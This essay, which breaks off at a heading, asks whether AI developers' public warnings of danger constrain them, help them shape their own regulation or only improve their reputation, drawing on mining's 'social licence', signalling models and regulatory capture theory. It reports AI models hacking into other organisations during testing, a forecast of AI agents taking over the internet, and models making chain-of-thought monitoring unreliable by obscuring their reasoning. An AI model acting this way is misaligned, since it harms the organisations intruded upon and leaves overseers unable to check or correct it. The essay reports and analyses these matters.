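# Whether public acknowledgement of danger constrains AI developers or legitimizes them

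## Social licence, admissions of danger and three possible outcomes

Frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have warned for years that their products could cause a catastrophe, and they have kept building them. Observers disagree about how an admission of danger (a company's public statement that its own activity could cause serious harm) affects the company. Some expect it to give outsiders leverage over the company. Others expect it to help the company shape its own regulation, or to improve its reputation without changing its conduct. Mining and energy companies have faced a similar problem for decades because they also depend on the tolerance of people they put at risk, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from mining.

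### The warnings of September 2026

Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic issued several warnings within seventeen days in September 2026. The first came on 6 September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences. He judged that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment (making a model try to do the right thing by human standards) or on monitoring to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

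Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Coxon accused the two firms of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger as saying he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

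Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He explained that he no longer thought investment in risk prevention was enough alone, and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. His most alarming forecast was that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry had to slow down. Both men promised access for outside evaluators, and Amodei specified the same access that employees have.

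On 23 September they took the message to the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told its members. Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing models and for keeping AI from building biological weapons. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes two different replies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the company heads were right, that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that the UK would make control of AI central to its G20 leadership the next year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such worries were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance.

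Such admissions were not new. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Where "social licence" comes from

Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, introduced the phrase "social licence to operate" to the industry in 1997. The year before, several million tonnes of tailings, the waste from processing ore, had poured out of the company's Marcopper mine into the Boac River on the Philippine island of Marinduque. The spill destroyed the region's water supply and forced 20,000 villagers to evacuate, as Jenkins recounts in *'Can I See Your Social Licence Please?'* (2018).

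The phrase caught on because it described a commercial difficulty. A mine has to be where the ore is, often for decades, and its neighbours can obstruct it. From 2008 to 2016 the accounting firm EY listed failure to earn a social licence among the ten largest business risks in mining. Newspapers adopted the term more slowly. Jenkins cites a review by Gehman, Lefsrud and Fast, who found the term in fewer than ten North American print articles a year up to 2002 and in more than 2,000 in 2016.

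A social licence is the informal, revocable acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects. By contrast, a state authority issues a legal permit with written conditions, and a company that loses its permit can usually appeal. Nobody issues a social licence, and no court can restore one. People withdraw it through protest, obstruction or political pressure, sometimes while every permit remains in force.

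Formal consent differs again, because it belongs to a defined group with a recognised right to say yes or no. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras gave up its exploration licences in New Zealand in the face of opposition from local iwi (Māori tribes) and other obstacles. Ruckstuhl, Thompson-Fawcett and Rae, whom Jenkins quotes on the case, argue that the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 had given Māori a way to grant or refuse permission long before companies talked about social licence. They object that the newer term treats a treaty partner as one "stakeholder" among many. Formal consent also leaves a record that others can inspect, whereas a company can claim a social licence after a year with little opposition.

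Two consultants to the mining industry, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, turned the idea of a social licence into a graded scale. At the bottom, the community withholds or withdraws the licence. A project that keeps to established legal, social and cultural norms gains legitimacy and acceptance, though acceptance may mean only that people tolerate the mine. If people also come to believe what the company tells them, usually through negotiation, the project gains credibility and acceptance rises to approval. At the top level, identification, people trust the company enough to risk loss through its actions, and they regard the project as partly their own.

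An admission of danger can move a company up or down this scale. A company that discloses something unwelcome about itself may seem more believable, which helps it towards approval. But it has also told people that the activity they are being asked to accept could harm them, and some will conclude that the activity does not deserve even the lowest grade of acceptance.

Jenkins wants to retire the term "social licence" because it suggests something sharply defined when the reality is fuzzy. He also quotes another writer's description of it as "largely invented by business, for business". Later uses reflect that origin. *Big Tech Corporations and AI* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2023) extends the idea from mining to large technology companies and proposes that digital businesses adopt it as a practice to foster trust and coordination with researchers, institutions and civil society. On that reading,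 a social licence is something a company cultivates. In mining, the harder question was whether the people affected could withdraw it. That depends on whether they, or someone acting for them, control something the company needs, such as land, permits, labour or capital.

### What a company can admit

The September statements were admissions of quite different kinds, and outsiders can do different things with each.

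A general warning, such as Altman's sentence to the Security Council, concerns the technology as a whole. His sentence includes no date, place or mechanism, so nobody can check it, and it applies to OpenAI's competitors as much as to OpenAI.

A specific disclosure identifies an incident, a finding or a safety measure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Outsiders can't debate questions like whether this excuses the models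 until a company has released the details.

The remaining kind is a promise to act at a threshold. Its strict form is a stop rule, which sets in advance the point at which an activity must halt. The closest equivalent among AI developers is the safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

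Pachocki's essay contains a general warning, a specific finding and a much weaker promise. The finding is a substantial concession about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to its answer. OpenAI has relied on this as its main means of checking whether alignment training works, but Pachocki reports that the company's own evaluations show it becoming less dependable. He explains that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise much of this in training, which gives models an incentive to tidy up what they write. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all. The promise is that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but the essay gives no capability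 level, test result or date for deciding when that is needed. Pachocki himself asks for a firmer arrangement, in which policies like the Preparedness Framework become mandatory safety bars for the whole industry and auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

Coxon's posts do not belong under any of these headings, because a departing employee's accusation is not an admission by the company. Hubinger's statement is harder to classify because he leads the relevant research and still worked at Anthropic when he wrote it, but he gave the 10% figure as his personal view.

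### Three outcomes and how to recognise them

Accountability is the outcome in which outsiders use an admission to change the company's conduct or impose a burden on it. It requires an outsider who relied on the admission, and then a change or burden that the company did not choose. Senator Bernie Sanders met the first condition within a day of Coxon's posts. He wrote that "the very people building this technology" concede the threat to humanity's future and announced a bill to pause AI development, Fortune reported. The second condition is unmet until something like that bill passes, because an announcement imposes no burden on a company. Amodei's offer of access also fails the second condition, because Anthropic volunteered it. The offer would begin to count if the evaluators published a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep quiet and the company then had to respond.

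Regulatory capture is the outcome in which rules, or their enforcement, come to serve the regulated company at the public's expense. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because companies sometimes ask for good rules. After Amodei's essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's proposals as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Both descriptions could fit the same statute, so identifying capture requires comparing the company's requests with the final text or the enforcement record and looking for a loss to the public, such as a safeguard dropped between draft and law or a burden that keeps out smaller rivals without making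 anyone safer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in several states, according to Axios. If a bill lost its audit clause after such an effort and then passed, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than any speech.

Reputational cover is the outcome in which an admission raises trust or reduces blame without a matching change in conduct. Showing this requires measuring both what the company did about the danger it described and how the admission affected opinion, by comparing views before and after it or between people who have and have not heard it. There is no cover if the company earned the trust by repairing the fault it admitted, or if it repaired nothing and lost trust. Suspicion about motive, such as the common charge that talk of doom is marketing, does not replace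 either measurement.

These outcomes can occur together. The Marcopper spill helped push the Philippine government to revise its mining legislation, tightening operating conditions and requiring miners to consult local authorities and indigenous groups. It also gave the industry the phrase "social licence", which companies have used ever since to describe their own good standing. Amodei's essay could similarly lead to more than one outcome. A testing law that came out of it might force Anthropic to hold back a model, which would be accountability, but also impose fixed costs that a large firm absorbs easily and a small one cannot, which would be a step towards capture. The essay might reassure customers well before Anthropic had slowed anything down.

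### Five questions for comparing cases

Because the outcomes overlap, asking the same questions about each admission, whether from a mine, an oil company or an AI laboratory, is more useful than judging a company as a whole.

1. What did the company admit?
2. Who could check it?
3. Who could stop the activity?
4. What did the admission cost the company?
5. What changed?

The second question is about independent verification, meaning a check by a party that the company does not select and cannot silence. OpenAI's account of the July intrusion does fairly well here, because Hugging Face could examine its own servers and had its own reasons to speak up. Pachocki's finding about monitoring does badly, since it rests on evaluations that OpenAI ran on its own models. An evaluator with an employee's access would help, but much would still depend on who picks the evaluator and who approves what it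 publishes.

On the third question, the September statements leave the decision to halt almost entirely to the companies, whose leaders complained of this when they asked governments to step in. People who cannot check an activity may still be able to stop it. For example, a village that cannot test the river can still block the road to the mine.

A company may lose nothing by warning about AI in general, since the warning applies to every developer. But disclosing its own failure can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a lower share price. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

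The last question is the easiest to get wrong, because a change that follows an admission may not result from it. Fortune noted that after the July intrusions both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. They would have had good reason to do so even if they had told nobody. Crediting the disclosure with the pause would require some evidence that outside pressure caused it, prolonged it or set conditions for ending it.

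## Why a company would say its product is dangerous

Most industries have played down evidence against their products. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the findings on smoking, and decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. AI developers raise that risk themselves, and people have argued for years about what they gain by doing so. Economists and sociologists had already tried to explain why companies publish unflattering facts about themselves or ask for rules they will have to obey. Their explanations lead to different expectations about what a company will do after it does either.

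### Warnings that a careless company would not copy

A warning is informative only if a company that did not mean it would have kept quiet. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner look for that assurance in costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink money at the start into something like a testing facility. It can also take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as those of continuing to verify its systems. Reducible costs, such as those of research on making models easier to interpret, are ones the company pays up front but may earn back. The brief discusses OpenAI's publication of a system card, a report on a model's risks, alongside GPT-4, and Anthropic's delay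 in releasing its chatbot, Claude.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the penalty for insincere admissions. Suppose a careful company and a careless one can each admit to a danger. An admission is worth B = $100 million to either company if the public believes it. Acting on the admission costs the careful company c = $60 million and the careless one $120 million. A company that admits the danger and does nothing risks a penalty of F = $500 million, which outsiders impose with probability p. The table gives each company's net gain in millions of dollars.

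| Company | Stays silent | Admits and acts | Admits only, p = 0.1 | Admits only, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | +40 | +50 | −50 |
| Careless | 0 | −20 | +50 | −50 |

At p = 0.1, the expected penalty for admitting the danger without acting on it is $50 million, less than the $100 million a company gains by being believed. Both companies therefore make empty admissions. Even the careful one makes $50 million that way, compared with $40 million if it also acts. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty rises to $150 million, and the careless company stays silent while the careful company admits the danger and deals with it. The public can then learn something from the admission.

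The careful company starts to act once 500p exceeds 60, at p = 0.12, but the careless one gives up empty words only when 500p exceeds 100, at p = 0.2. Between those values, both companies give the same warning, but only the careful one acts on it. The example also assumes that the public believes whoever speaks. If listeners noticed that every company was issuing the same warning, they would discount it, B would shrink, and the careless company would give up empty words at a lower p.

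Now suppose the careless company could deal with the danger for $80 million instead of $120 million. At p = 0.3 it would admit the danger and act, for a gain of $20 million. An admission would no longer show whether a company was careful or careless, but the people at risk would be better off because both companies would have acted.

Nobody can check a general warning about AI, so p is close to zero. An admission is more convincing when the company acts on it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release broadly. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, describes how Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before other developers caught up. Holding back a finished product costs sales, which a careless company would be reluctant to give up.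 It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost, because its partners got the model anyway and the announcement also advertised what Anthropic could build.

### Telling part of the truth

Real companies have mixed records and can choose which parts to publish. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled that choice. They define greenwash as releasing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. Greenwash can therefore consist entirely of true statements. They give the example of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

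Their model has a company with two activities. Each succeeds with probability r, which adds u to the company's value, or fails, which adds a smaller amount, d. The manager learns how each activity turned out with probability θ, and outsiders do not know how much the manager has learned. The manager cannot lie, because outsiders can verify anything the company publishes, but can keep quiet. The difficult case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. If the manager reports only the success, an activist may audit the company, find the failure and punish the company for hiding it. Lyon and Maxwell write α for the probability that the activist manages all this and P for the punishment, and they compare the expected punishment with the most that the company could gain by hiding the failure:

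η = αP / (u − d)

In the invented example above, the equivalent ratio is 0.5 at p = 0.1 and 1.5 at p = 0.3.

When η is zero, the manager always reports the success and hides the failure. As η rises, companies with middling prospects are the last to stop doing this. Once η reaches 1, the manager no longer benefits from reporting only successes, but can still choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A company that outsiders expect to fail publishes everything, because a success would surprise them and a failure would barely change their view. A company they expect to succeed publishes nothing, because it has little to gain from one more success and a good deal to lose from a failure.

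A company publishes nothing if its chance of success, r, is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that its manager knows each result. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, so a company with an 80% chance of success publishes nothing. If θ rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and the same company publishes everything. Outsiders can attribute silence to ignorance when managers often don't know their own results, but they assume a silent manager is hiding something when managers nearly always know.

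Campaigners who punish half-truths can therefore make a well-regarded company "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it. As a remedy, the two propose encouraging companies to adopt environmental management systems, which measure a company's own impacts and make it harder for the company to claim ignorance. Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities might do the same for AI developers, since everyone would know that the results existed.

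Even an admission of danger can be greenwash if it is general and the company withholds more damaging facts. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that disclose relatively benign impacts to appear transparent while masking their true performance. An AI developer could likewise talk freely about human extinction but leave out a failed test of its own. If this explanation is right, executives would speak frankly about the distant future but say little about their own incidents, at least until someone else could reveal them.

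Lyon has also studied "brownwashing", in which companies understate their environmental achievements. He concludes in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." An AI developer's audience includes worried employees, legislators and prospective shareholders, and a statement may be meant for only one of these groups.

### When practice does not follow the statement

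Sociologists offer an explanation that doesn't assume the company intends to mislead anyone. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the policies and offices that society expects of them but often leave their daily work unchanged, a separation they called decoupling. In return the organisations gain legitimacy, which Mark Suchman defined in 1995 as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it.

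In an AI company, the people who write the safety policy may be sincere, while other people set the release dates and worry about competitors. If policy and practice are decoupled in this way, companies should produce similar documents in similar language, and they should be more willing to discuss their policies than to let outsiders observe the work. Inspecting the work would then help more than heavier penalties for false statements, which would do little because nobody would have made any.

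Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the sociological idea of legitimacy to AI and distinguishes it from performance. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. The firms responded by imitating public institutions: they wrote rules in legal-sounding language and offered appeals, and Meta created an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions like a court. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. That question also remains unanswered when a chief executive describes a possible catastrophe and the company's precautions against it, because the people at risk learn how the company intends to manage the danger without being asked whether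 it may create it.

### Asking for rules

Besides warning the public, Altman and Amodei have asked governments for rules. This would not have surprised the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices. Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because it would have to share the cash with every newcomer.

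One of his cases is the regulation of trucks in the early 1930s, when they were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and therefore competed with trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, even though serving a second station does not make a truck more damaging to roads.

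Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though economists now associate it with him. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes him for overclaiming, above all with the words "as a rule". His own evidence also complicates the common assumption that rules favour the largest firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

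Sam Peltzman, another economist, holds a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his point that a rule can improve safety and still hold back competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business.

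In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they believed alcohol was evil, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the bars were shut. Regulators were also content, since such a law is easy to administer.

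The Baptists in Yandle's account are sincere, which helps the bootleggers, who could hardly campaign on their own behalf. Yandle described two separate groups, but in AI one person can belong to both. An executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also own shares in a company that a strict licensing law would protect from competition. If the commercial interest dominates, one would expect the company to favour rules that impose fixed costs on every developer and resist rules that mainly burden the company itself.

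### What people can do with the information

These explanations all concern the speaker, whereas *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) starts with the audience. It examines laws that force organisations to publish facts about their products or practices, and traces their effects through an "action cycle" that can break at any step. A law produces new information, users notice and weigh it, and some of them act differently. The organisation then has to notice the change in their behaviour, work out what caused it and respond.

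Restaurants in Los Angeles County have to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, so diners see it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Attempts by American states to publicise medical errors achieved much less, although the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that such errors were killing between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. Investigators struggled to distinguish errors from other bad outcomes. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and followed the advice of doctors, family and friends, and location and insurance limited their choice anyway.

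Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a policy having an effect and achieving its purpose. A food label meant to reduce the risk of heart disease might lead a shopper to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which does not reduce that risk. Similarly, a customer who switches chatbots after hearing a warning changes the companies' market shares but not necessarily the danger.

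People who learn that an Anthropic researcher puts the risk of human extinction above 10% can do little with the figure, since cancelling a subscription does not reduce their own exposure. Similarly, Fung and colleagues note that hazard labels had little impact partly because workers could not easily change jobs or improve conditions. Investors, large corporate customers and the companies' own engineers have more leverage, but they have no agreed measure for comparing how dangerous different developers are. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who were supposed to use it. Those policies were backed by law, whereas executives can choose what form their warnings take.

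But a duty to disclose can have an effect before anyone reads the disclosures. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public, because they expected a reaction.

### The dispute over the AI companies' motives

Critics of the AI companies have used several of these explanations, usually without the theory behind them. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, argues that the warnings divert attention from present harms. In March 2023, when executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's view, talk of future catastrophe made those problems look small and implied that only the makers of the systems could control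 them. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives observed the moratorium. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating wording from the May 2023 statement on extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence shows that the warnings reached a powerful politician, but not that they changed her mind about the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives ever secretly agreed on such a strategy, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. The argument also depends on whether fear of catastrophe displaces concern about present harm, which researchers have tested in experiments.

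Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar charge after the September 2026 warnings. She told the Associated Press that the companies were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military systems that already help kill people. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), includes hacking incidents among the subjects the warnings distract from. Hacking is a poor example, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own hacking incidents in July and Amodei's essay was about a hostile network of AI agents. The charge is more plausible for warfare and surveillance.

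The analysts and former government evaluators in the same report thought the companies wanted public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight, and pointed to the midterm elections and the two stock listings. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, described leading companies building a wall around their sector "and then using the safety as the reason". By presenting themselves as the safest bet, they could attract the capital and computing power that smaller competitors need. This is Stigler's control over entry, with investors in place of the state. It works only if investors find the warnings reassuring, and some might instead expect lawsuits and strict laws. Rolfes inferred the companies' motives from their timing, without access to internal documents.

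A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which weakens the suspicion that it took up the subject just before selling shares. That history does not answer Yandle's point, because a company can want a profitable rule for a long time. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is a better answer because it involves a sacrifice, but its value as a signal depends on how much OpenAI gave up.

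Some of the harshest suspicion comes from people who want less regulation. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Kayser-Bril also thinks the danger is overblown, but wants governments to be tougher on the harms AI already causes.

The digital rights group Fight for the Future took a different position from all of these critics. Its director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer's statement, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), calls for lawmakers to work with independent experts and affected communities on strict regulation that does not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest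 companies. This position is consistent, because whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who profits from saying so, and people can accept a company's warning without accepting the remedy it proposes.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 that AI leaders' warnings were sincere. If fear of extinction served the technology industry, he reasoned, most of its leaders would be spreading it, but instead they were playing it down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman, by contrast, wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both he and Amodei had adopted a more optimistic tone as their companies grew, which Lovely attributed mainly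 to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. An employee at one of the leading companies had told him that the concern was usually genuine in private.

The early statements are Lovely's best evidence, because Altman made them when he had much less to sell. The comparison with other executives is weaker. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and would lose from a slowdown, so Huang's indifference is weak evidence of what a warning might do for OpenAI. One reader replied that Altman's record was also consistent with using fear to win funding and support, then abandoning it once safety interfered with profit. Lovely largely agreed that some people might have exploited the fear, though he guessed that Altman's was sincere in 2015.

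Lovely expected commercial pressure to make executives play down the danger, but in September 2026, with two stock listings approaching, they were warning of it more loudly than ever. Perhaps warnings had become good for business, or perhaps the executives had seen things inside their companies that alarmed them enough to speak out despite the listings. The July intrusions lend some support to the second explanation, but both could be true.

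### What motive leaves open

Even if a company confessed its motive for admitting danger, that would not be enough to predict the admission's effect. A sincere executive can help write a law that shuts out competitors, just as sincere Baptists helped the bootleggers. A company acting purely for money can also benefit the people at risk, as the careless company with the $80 million repair bill does in the invented example. Even a cynical promise can constrain a company if outsiders can enforce it.

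Motives are also hard to establish. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay in the Tech Trenches newsletter, declines to call the company's warnings marketing because "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you". It judges Anthropic by what became of its commitments instead.

Motive does matter where nobody can check. When p is close to zero, a company that cares only about money has no reason to act on its warning, but one that fears the danger itself may spend the $60 million anyway. For now, AI developers do much of the testing on their most advanced models under roughly those conditions, so the public has to rely on their good faith more than it would accept with a mining company.

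## Mining cases: how local consent was won and lost

People who live near a mine can cost the company money, so they do not have to rely on its good faith. In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) tried to find out how much by examining 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts between mines and their neighbours. They also interviewed 45 people in confidence, mostly finance, legal and sustainability staff at mining and oil companies.

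### What delay costs

Opponents blockaded the project in 25 of the 50 conflicts. At least one person died in 21 of the 50, and 15 ended with the project suspended or abandoned. The disputes were most often about pollution and access to water and other natural resources, followed by the lack of any chance to consent at the outset.

Interviewees mentioned lost production more often than any other cost. Several reported that a mine costing $3–5 billion to build lost about $20 million in net present value for every week that conflict delayed it. The published accounts of one Latin American mine gave a similar weekly figure, with a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 adding $750 million to its costs. Smaller disruptions could still be expensive for their size. A camp doing early exploration lost about $10,000 a day, and at one site a conflict that shut down a few power lines halted the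 whole operation, at $750,000 a day.

Companies often overlooked their managers' time. In some firms, assets that brought in a tenth of the income or less took up more than 80% of senior managers' time. One company reviewed about a dozen projects and attributed more than $6 billion of costs over two years to non-technical risks, which include permit delays and national politics as well as local conflict. Its staff used the figure to get the board's attention.

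Stoppages were disproportionately common during feasibility, when a company is still working out whether and how to build, and during construction. Franks and colleagues give several reasons. Residents are feeling the effects for the first time, often along with an influx of temporary workers. Campaigners have dates to organise around, such as the impact assessment and the final investment decision. The company has also spent relatively little and can still leave. Once a mine is running, changes are expensive to retrofit, and the revenue gives the company and the government a reason to defend it. Companies are more likely to withdraw or redesign a project when they meet opposition early. Later on, they tend to adjust the design or add social programmes, and those programmes compensate people for the damage without reducing it.

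The researchers chose conflicts that were already serious and well documented, so 15 in 50 is not the probability that local opposition will stop an ordinary mine. The sample also includes no peaceful mines, so it can't show what keeps the peace. The cost estimates are weak for a different reason, because some came from people whose departments gain influence when conflict looks expensive, although the Latin American accounts provide some support for the largest estimate.

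Putting a price on conflict can also backfire. One company had added a 50% margin to a construction budget to cover delays caused by its neighbours. Franks and colleagues warn that firms may become good at building such costs into their plans without addressing the causes.

The table compares seven mines on three of the five questions: who could check the danger, who could stop the work, and what changed.

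| Mine | Who could check the danger | Who could stop the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conga, Peru | Foreign experts, after protests began | Protesters and the national government | Construction suspended in 2011 |
| Quellaveco, Peru | Participants in a regional dialogue | Local opponents, by delaying investment | Redesigned, opened in 2022 |
| Tambogrande, Peru | Experts working with opponents | Residents, investors and the state | Abandoned in 2003 |
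| Ekati, Canada | A monitoring agency with a majority of Indigenous appointees | Governments and licensing boards | Opened in 1998 and ran for decades |
| Brumadinho, Brazil | An auditor paid by the company | The company and regulators | Dam collapsed in 2019 |
| Juukan Gorge, Australia | Traditional owners and archaeologists | The company | Rock shelters destroyed in 2020 |
| Cobre Panamá, Panama | Auditors hired by the government | Blockaders and the Supreme Court | Shut since November 2023 |

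### Two Peruvian disputes over water

Before a mining company can build in Peru, it has to submit an environmental impact study describing much of the expected damage. The plan for Conga, a gold and copper project in the northern region of Cajamarca, called for using two high-altitude lakes to supply the mine with water and two others to hold its waste. The company promised to replace the lost water with reservoirs, and the national government approved the study in 2010.

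Many residents did not believe the promise. The American company Newmont, Conga's majority owner, already ran the Yanacocha gold mine nearby. In 2000 a truck had spilled mercury from Yanacocha along a road through several villages, poisoning hundreds of people. Protests against Conga grew into a regional strike in November 2011, and at the end of the month the owners suspended construction at the government's request.

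The government then hired three foreign experts to review the study. In 2012 they recommended sparing two of the lakes and enlarging the reservoirs. Newmont accepted, but its opponents wanted no mine at all. In July five people died in clashes over the project. According to Franks and colleagues, Newmont reported capital spending of $1.455 billion on Conga between 2010 and 2012. The company later stopped counting the deposit among its reserves.

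At Quellaveco, a copper project in the south, the mining company Anglo American faced similar fears. Highland farmers expected to lose water, commercial growers downstream worried about irrigation, and many people objected to permanently changing the course of the region's main river. Protests halted investment there too. But a newly elected regional government brought the parties together, and after long negotiations Anglo American agreed to a fundamental redesign. The company would take water from other sources and completely restore the river's course after mining ended.

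The redesign raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion, as Anglo American confirmed in 2014, and led the company to postpone its final decision. It approved the project in 2018 and produced the first copper in 2022. At $20 million a week, about 85 weeks of delay would cost as much as the $1.7 billion increase. The comparison is rough because the weekly figure comes from other mines, but it shows why an expensive concession can make commercial sense to a company that expects years of obstruction.

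Quellaveco is a clear example of accountability, because outsiders used what they knew about the project to impose a change that Anglo American had not chosen. Conga's opponents won more, because they kept the lakes, but several people died in the dispute. The two disputes differed in at least three ways that might explain the results, though two cases are too few to show which differences mattered. Anglo American negotiated before it committed to building, whereas Newmont offered changes after construction had begun. The Quellaveco talks had a local convener, while the review of Conga came from a national government that had already approved the project. The mercury spill had also damaged Newmont's reputation.

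### When residents voted

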